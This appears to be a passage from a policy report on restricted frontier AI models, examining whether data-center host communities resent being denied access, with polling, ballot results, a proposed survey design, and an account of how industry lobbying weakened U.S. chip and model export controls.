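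| Order 14409's clause | Eligible for tools and perhaps models | Not named | Not named | Indirect benefit from a safer hospital |
| Drapeau's bargain | Less risk of higher bills | Less risk of higher bills | Less risk of higher bills | Less risk of higher bills; perhaps better local services |
| Leicht's deal | Nothing, since it covers other countries | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public computing | Little | Little, unless the program admits businesses | Computing time | Nothing directly |
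| Public ownership | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | A yearly payment |

The laboratory benefits most from wider access. It can explain why it needs a powerful model, and the university has staff who know how to apply. The retired driver benefits most from money, which the driver would receive whether or not the government restricted models.

The software company is the most worrying case. It isn't important enough to be a priority for defenders and is too small to have a security department that would impress a developer. It also competes with larger companies that may be on the approved list. Its owner knows that better models exist and wants one, so resentment is much more likely than in the driver's case. Anthropic's existing Defense Access tier is open to individuals, so it might help this company more than any scheme in the table, if Anthropic counts checking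 dental software for flaws as defensive work.

### The price of widening access

Vetting costs don't shrink with the size of the applicant. Suppose a developer must spend $60,000 a year to meet the security requirements. A large bank would hardly notice, but the software company would spend 4 percent of its $1.5 million revenue on staying approved. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns against creating "unnecessary barriers for startups" in safety rules, but an AI company that does its own vetting can create the same barriers. One remedy would be for a trade association or state agency to vet many small companies at once. The association would then have to accept some responsibility when a member misused the model.

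Adding users also creates more opportunities for theft. As a hypothetical example, if each approved organization had a 1 percent chance of losing a login to criminals in a given year, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of at least one theft would be about 39 percent with 50 organizations and 87 percent with 200. The newest members would probably be easier to steal from than the first ones. Starks reported that health care had 804 large data breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people, and that the FBI named the sector the top target for ransomware.

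A stolen login is less serious than a stolen model because the developer can monitor the account and close it, but a thief might still need only a weekend to find a useful flaw. That risk is a strong argument for giving hospitals the results of a test instead of an account, even though an account would make them feel more included.

Benefits can also look like a bribe. Studies of other unpopular projects have found that compensation sometimes reduces opposition and sometimes increases it. A payment that covers the cost of something the company uses, such as a substation, is the easiest to defend, because the company is only paying for its own use. A payment to every citizen is also fairly easy to defend, since nobody has to approve anything to get it.

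Access to a restricted model would be the hardest benefit to justify. Suppose a developer says Mythos is too dangerous for the public and then gives accounts to a county that approved its data center. Approving the data center doesn't make the county's staff any better at keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals. Residents of the next county would reasonably conclude either that the company was taking a reckless risk to get its permit or that the model had never been very dangerous.

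## Whether host communities connect data center costs with access to models

Giving a county access to a restricted model would win support only if residents wanted the model, and there is little sign that they do. People who fight data centers talk mostly about electricity, water, land and public money. Their complaint closest to access is usually that somebody else gets the profits.

### What two communities got

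By April 2026 the United States had more than 4,000 data centers in operation and 3,000 more planned or under construction, according to Harvard's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* (2026). Developers promise host communities jobs and property tax revenue.

Data centers have delivered the promised tax benefits in Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, which has about 200 of them. County officials put the revenue at nearly $900 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and at roughly $26 for every dollar the county spends on services for them. Much of it comes from taxing the computers inside. The county cut its tax on homes from $1.235 per $100 of value in 2012 to $0.805 in 2025. The difference is about $3,000 a year on a $700,000 house, although rising home prices would have allowed some of that cut anyway.

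The promise about jobs is weaker. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which does research for Virginia's legislature, reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that a typical data center needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it opens. The commission found that most data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Some neighbors complained of a constant low hum, though it is rarely loud enough to damage hearing.

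Higher electricity bills would be spread more widely than the tax revenue. The commission estimated that by 2040 growing demand, mostly from data centers, could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to the bill of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility. That is at most $444 a year, so a Loudoun homeowner would still gain more from the tax revenue than they lost on electricity. But a Dominion customer in a county with no data centers would pay the same increase and get none of the tax revenue. The people who lose money may therefore live far from the data centers, while the noise affects a few streets nearby. Even Loudoun has become warier, and in 2025 it ended automatic approval for new data centers.

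Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in southwest Memphis, got a much worse deal. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed Colossus, a huge computing site for AI, in an empty appliance factory a few miles away. It ran the site partly on gas turbines, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines there, none with an air permit. The county later permitted 15. The city agreed to spend a quarter of its property tax revenue from xAI on areas within five miles of the site. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traced much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and the lack of public oversight.

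Boxtown has as much reason as any neighborhood to connect its burdens with access to models. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents out much of the computing hardware. According to its offering documents, Anthropic can use about 325,000 processors at Colossus and its sister site, and Google can use about 110,000. Both companies have given their strongest models to approved users first, though which models run in Memphis is not public. Boxtown has been through something similar before. A 1961 photograph shows two residents hauling firewood on a cart in front of a power plant, at a time when some homes in the neighborhood still had no electricity.

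Yet the campaign in Memphis has been about air and oversight. The city's draft ordinance on large data centers listed their electricity demand, backup generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment and water use (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

### How much opposition there is

In March 2026, 71 percent of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001. Opposition to data centers did not differ meaningfully by age, education or income. Fifty-six percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

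Local votes have largely matched the poll. In June, Monterey Park, California, became the first U.S. city to ban data centers by public vote (GovTech, *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers*, 2026). On November 3, the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Elsewhere, voters passed five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated thirteen measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. By mid-November, the side that wanted limits had won 46 of the year's 47 measures, with four more votes due in December (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

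Nine of the 40 results had no legal force, and 21 came from Ohio. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, Mahoney reported, so they appeared where opponents had already organized. But the margin was too wide for that to explain it fully.

Counts of stopped projects vary much more, because the trackers count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) included projects that opponents had only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gave the same group's second-quarter figures. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) used public records to estimate outright cancellations in the third quarter. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, made its own estimate of these cancellations (Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations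 double*, reported that by Relae's count local governments formally denied seven projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

| Period in 2026 | Source of the count | Outcome counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
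| July to September | Heatmap News | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| July to September | Relae, in McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The figures cannot show whether opposition grew from one quarter to the next, and one of the two estimates for the summer is twice the other. Heatmap thinks even its total is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

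Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had also paused or banned data centers by October, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). New York paused new environmental permits for the largest ones statewide for up to a year. Many of these rules don't block an actual project, since governments are increasingly acting before anyone has proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, although more new facilities are heading for rural ones (Tilton, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, 2026).

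Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the capacity held up by the bans at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that opponents tend to beat speculative proposals and lose to well-funded ones. Their *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* describes Saline Township, Michigan, which voted against a project backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let them build.

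If opponents stopped enough data center projects to make computing power scarce, developers would have another reason to keep their most expensive models from the public. Residents' opposition would then prolong the public's lack of access to these models, which hardly any residents mention. This is still unlikely, since opponents have stopped only 2.3 of 38 gigawatts.

### The reasons residents give

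In April Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned quality-of-life concerns, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other economic costs. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs, and few mentioned any benefit that AI might bring them personally.

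Concerns about money were more prominent in a survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, an advisory firm. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, reported that 67 percent cited rising energy bills and 59 percent cited the prospect that AI's gains would go mainly to companies. Percentages that high suggest that respondents chose from a list, which reminds people of worries they would not have raised themselves.

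Campaigners heard similar things in person. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on a door. In Texas the complaint was about public money. The state's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost $3.3 billion, and James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, campaigned to end it. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers" (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

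Rodriguez is describing whole communities that feel cheated, which is fraternal relative deprivation, the kind that tends to lead to political action. But the comparison is between a school and a tax break, so voters could settle the grievance by ending the exemption, without changing anyone's access to a model.

Most opponents also don't live near a data center, or don't know that they do. Bove's headline figure was that 8 percent of opponents live near one, but that counts only those who said they knew they did. Another 15 percent thought they might. Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center and that living nearby had little effect on opinions, so personal experience of noise or higher bills cannot account for most of the opposition.

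### The reasons commentators give

Commentators often see opposition to data centers as part of a broader dispute over AI. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Fortune that even people without a data center nearby now object to them, and that "what they oppose is AI." Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) called the centers a proxy for public feeling about AI and described a fight over whether democratic institutions or a few executives will control the technology. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar point about who benefits and who pays in *The Problem of Data Centers*.

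Vila's explanation fits people who live far from any site, and the Pew finding supports it. It fits Gallup's open answers less well, because most opponents named water, energy, pollution or money, and only a minority named AI. Some people who dislike AI for vague reasons may find it easier to talk about water, but the number of protests isn't enough evidence to show what residents really mean.

Schneier and Sanders come closest to connecting data center costs with access to models. They accept the local complaints and suggest that, for some people, opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to express concern about AI. They also call developers' warnings about dangerous models "more marketing than principled concern about safety." Someone persuaded by both arguments would resent the data centers and distrust Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos. But Schneier and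 Sanders propose taxes on AI computing, state regulation and a publicly controlled alternative to the companies' systems, and don't ask Anthropic to release anything.

### Whether anyone asks for the models

Neither the reasons Gallup described nor the ballot measures of November 3 include the complaint that outsiders can use a model that residents cannot. The measures dealt with bans, pauses, zoning, public votes on large projects and, in Perry, Ohio, financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives. The closest concern is the general question of who benefits, which Victoria Harrington of South Paris, Maine, raised in an opinion piece contrasting AI's "weightless" image with its demand for energy.

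What companies offer towns is indirect evidence of what residents want, since the companies have good reason to find out what would win a town over. Bove reported that OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to cover the energy costs of their data centers, and that Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements about the benefits to local economies. A developer in Pennsylvania offered residents $10,000 checks, which some refused (AFP's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026)). Industry allies quoted by Fortune (2026) advised developers to talk to residents earlier and support community projects. None of these offers includes access to better models. A company might avoid offering it for safety reasons, but a town that really wanted it would probably have asked by now.

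There are good reasons to expect few residents near data centers to complain that they bear the costs without getting access to restricted models. A Boxtown resident can buy the same version of Fable 5 as someone in Manhattan, so living beside a data center doesn't change what a person can use. The people who most want Mythos are security researchers and programmers, who are a small part of any town. And someone who opposes data centers in order to slow AI down is unlikely to demand access to more powerful models.

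This evidence does not measure how often residents complain about bearing data center costs without getting access to the models. Gallup asked for reasons in the same month that Anthropic first withheld Mythos Preview, when few people could have had a view on it. Pollsters also tend to put rare answers under "other," and residents may have raised the point at zoning hearings that no reporter attended. A researcher could learn more by searching hearing transcripts or the reports that residents send to a map run by the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich. The map drew nearly 4,000 reports in its first month, according to Blue Amp's *The Cloud Has to Land Somewhere*. The complaint is probably rare among organized opponents, but its frequency among everyone else is not yet known.

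### What the paired questions found

The best evidence that people connect data centers with how AI is governed comes from the AI Policy Institute's June survey. It gave voters three pairs of options about a local data center, and each pair included a ban worded the same way.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or a data center with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
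| Ban, or a data center with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| AI guardrails, or no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points when the data center came with guardrails. Excluding people who were not sure, it fell from 73 percent to 45 percent. Support fell even though the guardrails did not address the complaints that residents raise most, such as power prices and noise. The guardrails applied to the AI systems in the building, and combined rules on safety and openness, "security standards," measures against extreme dangers, and help for workers, such as retraining.

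The obvious interpretation is that some opposition to data centers comes from worry about AI, and that safety rules ease that worry. If so, access controls, as a kind of safety rule, might make voters slightly more willing to accept data centers, not less willing as the resentment view assumes.

The result doesn't settle the question, because the survey offered the guardrails as a bundle. A voter worried about losing a job might have switched because of the retraining, without caring about extreme risks. A long list of protections also sounds reassuring whatever is on it. And the phrase "no AI-specific rules" may have pushed people toward the ban in the first pair, in which case the 57 percent is too high and the guardrails had less effect than they seemed to. Most importantly for the argument about access, none of the options mentioned who could use the models. Respondents had to guess whether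 "security standards" meant keeping hackers out of the building or keeping Mythos away from the public.

The institute also overstated how much local support guardrails would win for a developer. It reported that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accepted a local data center with guardrails, but those figures must come from the third pair, which did not include a ban. When a ban was available, only 47 percent of all voters picked the regulated data center, so a developer who read the higher numbers as local consent could face unexpected opposition.

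### An experiment that would test the link

A pollster could test the connection by separating the bundled items and adding a sentence about access. The design below randomly assigns respondents to five groups, and each person sees only one version.

| Group | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| A | A company wants to build a data center near them, with no AI-specific rules |
| B | The same data center, with safety and security rules for the AI |
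| C | The same data center, with job protections such as retraining |
| D | The same as B, and the company's strongest model is only for approved organizations, none of them local |
| E | No data center is planned, but the company follows the rules in B and limits its model as in D |

Groups A to D would choose between the data center and a ban. Everyone would then say whether a company should be allowed to give only vetted users access to a model that is very good at hacking, and whether the arrangement they had read about was fair to people like them.

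Comparing B with A would show the effect of safety rules without job protections, and comparing C with A would show the effect of job protections without safety rules. Comparing D with B would show whether learning about the restriction makes people more hostile to the data center. Comparing D with E matters most for the controls, because both groups read about the same restriction but only D would have a data center nearby. If support for vetting were lower in D than in E, the local burden would be adding to opposition to the controls.

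The resentment view predicts more support for a ban in D than in B, and less support for vetting in D than in E. If only the first difference appeared, resentment would be turning people against the data center but not against the access controls. Support for a ban could instead be lower in D than in B if respondents saw the restriction as an additional safeguard.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points between two groups, the pollster would need about 1,570 people in each, or roughly 7,850 in all, somewhat more than Milltown Partners surveyed. The sample should include many people who live within five miles of a data center, since the theory is about host communities. The pollster should question everyone again a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

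Group D learns about the exclusion from the pollster, so a difference would show what a campaign could achieve by telling residents about it, but little about what they feel now. To learn that, the pollster should ask everyone what they think of local data centers, in their own words, before mentioning models. Someone would then have to read nearly 8,000 answers and count how many mention access unprompted.

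## Who pushes controls back: the politics of export controls

Controls on AI have weakened several times since January 2025, though few residents near data centers ask for better models. Federal officials scrapped a worldwide rule on AI chips, reversed a ban on one chip, approved sales of a stronger one, and cut the time they would get to examine new models. For most of these changes, reporters recorded who asked for them. If resentment undoes controls, resentful voters should appear in those accounts.

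### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of voters

Suppose an export rule costs one chipmaker $5 billion a year and gives each of 260 million American adults added safety worth $30 a year. The total benefit is $7.8 billion, so the rule is worth keeping. But few people would campaign to protect $30, while the company could spend $50 million on lobbying and, if it won, make the money back a hundred times over within a year.

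The economist Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group benefit from a policy whether or not they helped to win it, so most leave the work to others. A small group with a lot at stake has less of this problem, and a single company has none. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, describes how Stigler, another economist, applied the idea to regulation in 1971. He argued that industries often get the rules they want because voters have little reason to study the subject. He overstated this, since within a decade Congress had deregulated airlines and trucking, and industries had to follow environmental rules they had fought.

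The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed for more outcomes in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which sorted policies by who benefits and who bears the burden.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | A tax loophole for one industry |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Chipmakers and cloud companies fighting over scarce chips |
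| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Limits on selling chips to China |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social Security |

Entrepreneurial politics is so named because someone, often an ambitious politician, has to organize the many people who benefit. Most access controls on models also fall in this category, since they make everyone a little safer from hackers while a few developers lose sales. People who can't use the model also lose something, but each loses so little that they are as hard to organize as the people the control protects.

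Voters can still matter. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, explains that politicians sometimes heed an unorganized public because they expect it to get angry and vote, provided that voters can trace the problem to them. The IBM Center for The Business of Government gives the example of Medicare, the health program for older Americans. In 1988 Congress expanded the program and charged retirees at once for benefits they would get later. Retirees, who could see the charge and knew who had voted for it, protested, and Congress repealed the law. Someone who can't use Mythos sees no such charge, and would have trouble saying whether Anthropic, the NSA or Trump was to blame.

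Repeal is only one danger to a reform. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, compared changes in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields to find out why some lasted after Congress passed them. The durable ones broke up the old alliance of officials and companies and gave new groups a reason to defend the change. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) cites airline deregulation, after which the government abolished the agency that had set fares, several old carriers collapsed, and others invested heavily in the new system, leaving hardly anybody to bring the old rules back. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) calls this self-reinforcing feedback. A policy can also undermine itself by creating opponents faster than supporters.

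Chip controls create political feedback that works against keeping them. They leave Nvidia, the company with the most to gain from repeal, rich and intact, while the people they protect would not notice losing anything if the controls were repealed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese firms had found ways to buy or rent them through other countries. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close partners could buy the chips with few limits, about 120 other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, and China, Russia and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. The rule also created the first American export control on a model's parameters, which applied to closed models that took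 more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

Nvidia objected at once that the caps would push foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft wanted to keep the security requirements but drop the caps, which applied to friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel. The European Commission disliked that the rule put ten EU members in the top tier and seventeen below it. In April, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule. Anthropic instead asked the department to keep and tighten it, partly because of smuggling. Nvidia dismissed stories of chips smuggled in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters as "tall tales".

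On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule was to take effect, the department dropped it. Officials repeated the companies' argument that the rule would stifle innovation and foreign governments' argument that it would insult dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, on a trip that produced large chip deals. Voters had no visible part in the lobbying or the decision, and few could have described the rule. The department also dropped the control on model parameters, although the lobbying had been almost entirely about chips.

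### The H20, the H200 and the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to sell in China under the earlier limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license for it, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, went to Trump in person and argued that Chinese developers who couldn't buy American chips would build on Huawei's, and that America would lose its influence over the world's AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, made much the same argument in public.

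In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would approve the sales. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. About 20 security experts and former officials signed a letter of protest, but it had no effect. Nvidia still sold few of the chips, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

The next dispute divided American companies. In the fall of 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips, supported it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who led the effort, argued that American startups and universities shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese companies. Of all these disputes, this one came closest to a complaint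 about exclusion, and the people complaining wanted a tighter control.

Nvidia replied that no American customer faced a shortage of chips. On December 3, 2025, Huang saw Trump and then met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, and told reporters that the act would hurt the country more than the Diffusion Rule. Within days, negotiators left the act out of the final bill. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip several times more powerful than the H20, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. Voters played no part in these decisions either. The AI Policy Institute found the following June that nearly two-thirds of voters favored limits on sharing AI with China and other adversaries, but no official lost anything by ignoring them.

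### The smuggling inquiry

Exactly a year after those meetings, Huang testified under oath before the same committee. He told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

The inquiry centers on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* traces how the company got its chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. Three weeks later a newly created Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions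 of dollars and spent them on chips, which sellers could ship without a license because the buyer was officially Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

Few people outside the industry followed this until November 2026, when reporters revealed Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied giving her confidential information, and a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

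At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible "cover-up," and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, called the affair a "huge national security scandal," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Huang still defended selling older chips to China when the government permits it, which the Alabama Republican Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable." In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the committee that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first, which was roughly the principle of the GAIN AI Act.

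The administration had already begun to tighten its own rules. On November 16 it started requiring licenses for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they could not buy. This brought back part of what the Diffusion Rule had tried to do, eighteen months after officials dropped it.

In July, congressional negotiators had put three chip measures into the next defense bill over China's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the White House in September to soften or remove them (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). After the scandal broke, lawmakers and advocates thought the measures were more likely to pass (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur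 laws to tighten China’s access*). On the day of the hearing, Scott gave the last approval the negotiators needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The tightening is more modest than the speeches suggest. One of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. But Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, and Washington would continue to approve H200 sales case by case, so the act would keep the limit where Nvidia had already pushed it. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies, and *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accused Washington of protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

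Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, stood by Huang throughout. Congress acted anyway, as the textbook account of voters would predict. Public support for keeping AI from China had no effect for a year and a half, until a scandal made it easy to say who was to blame. Public opinion then worked in favor of stricter controls.

### The order that a phone call stopped

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some were already in the air when the White House canceled the ceremony, about three hours before the start. The draft order asked developers to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the draft already contained the clause denying any power to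 license models.

Sacks had left his White House post in March. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that Sacks phoned Trump that morning without telling White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down in the race with China, and that a later government might make the voluntary system mandatory. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied killing the order (The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

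Trump may already have been inclined to agree with the callers. One person told Axios that he "just hates regulation," and Cai and colleagues heard that the White House put off the signing partly because several chief executives couldn't attend at short notice. Semafor gave industry more of the credit, reporting that the lobbying worked because Musk and others had allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

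The companies disagreed about the order. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models would probably have faced review first, favored it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, so an orderly 90-day process may have looked like an improvement. Stigler would have suspected another motive, since a leading company loses less from a rule that its rivals also have to follow.

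Some of Trump's own supporters wanted more regulation. That same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter asking for mandatory testing. On May 22, the day after the order fell through, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

Trump signed a new version of the order twelve days after shelving the old one. It set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in the draft but longer than the 14 that some in the industry had asked for. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with shortening the review and with keeping the system voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The lobbying firm BGR thought he had won the battle and "lost the war," because the rest of the order was practically the same. Both can be right,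 since a few calls cut the review by two-thirds but left in place a process that could grow.

RUSI asked whether a proper security review needs at least 30 days, or whether 30 days was just the period that could be negotiated. Judging by that fortnight, it was the latter.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on May 26 that without a settled process, the government would respond to the next scare in a panic. Seventeen days later the Commerce Department sent the directive that took Fable 5 offline.

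### Who needs a worldwide market

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticized Fable 5's hidden limits, made the commercial case against delays on June 26, during the shutdown. In passages quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Ball argued that developers earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces what they can earn. He also argued that investors in data centers have assumed that American companies can sell AI worldwide, and wrote that "no one is building $100 billion dollar data centers" to serve only the companies that Washington approves.

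Suppose a model sells at full price for six months. A 30-day wait then uses up a sixth of that time, and a 90-day wait uses up half. But the loss depends on whether competitors wait too. If every developer waits 30 days, the six months start later but are no shorter. Companies in the government's program lose sales to any rival outside it, including the makers of Chinese open-weight models.

The point about data centers is stronger, but only against long restrictions. The limited phases of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon lasted about two weeks each, or some 8 percent of a six-month window, which is too little for a lender to notice. A year-long rule limiting each new model to a hundred companies would matter to lenders. Ball has an interest in this debate, because he announced in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he would build a team shaping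 OpenAI's policy on frontier models.

The argument matters politically because many groups could come to support it. Chipmakers, builders, banks and power companies all lose money if developers can't sell what data centers produce, and so do counties that rely on taxing the computers inside. Each new data center adds to the number of people with a reason to oppose access controls, which is an example of Patashnik's self-undermining feedback.

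Strict access controls would help residents who want to keep a data center out, because a developer with fewer customers needs fewer data centers. If host communities considered access, some would have good reason to want it restricted.

### Allied governments after the June directive

Foreign governments helped end the Diffusion Rule by complaining about it, but they responded more quietly to the Fable 5 shutdown. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian, France, but did not discuss the directive. The clearest protest came from technology and security executives inside and outside the United States, who signed a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls and commit to a transparent process.

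Many governments now talk about AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to use AI that no foreign government can switch off. Around the time of the directive, the European Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package with plans for European open-source tools and cloud capacity. A British group that includes the defense companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national program builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February.

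The directive can't have started these efforts, because the Commission must have spent months on its package and Latam-GPT came before Anthropic had withheld anything. The shutdown gave supporters of these efforts a vivid example, and RUSI expects such episodes to push poorer countries toward open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

A government that switches to a model on its own servers is no longer subject to the American control, even though the control is unchanged on paper. This puts pressure on Washington mostly through companies that fear losing the business. In 2025, after Trump's tariffs had alarmed Europe, Microsoft publicly promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services there. Industry raised a related worry with officials writing the May order, that sharing a model with Washington for 90 days might stop a developer from sharing it with allies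 who wanted to run their own safety tests.

### When a company borrows the public's anger

Companies have done by far the most to loosen controls on AI. Nvidia had a part in every retreat on chip controls, and Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg took part in phone calls before the retreat on model controls. Foreign governments come second. They complained about the Diffusion Rule, and Beijing held back the H20 for its own reasons, but otherwise they mostly gave American companies an argument for looser controls. The resentful public did not cause any of these decisions.

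Chip rules are a weak test of the resentment view, because the people they exclude live abroad and can't vote in American elections. Controls on models do exclude Americans, but they are only eight months old. The shutdown of Fable 5 was the obvious occasion for a popular revolt, but the shutdown ended after Anthropic built a new classifier and negotiated.

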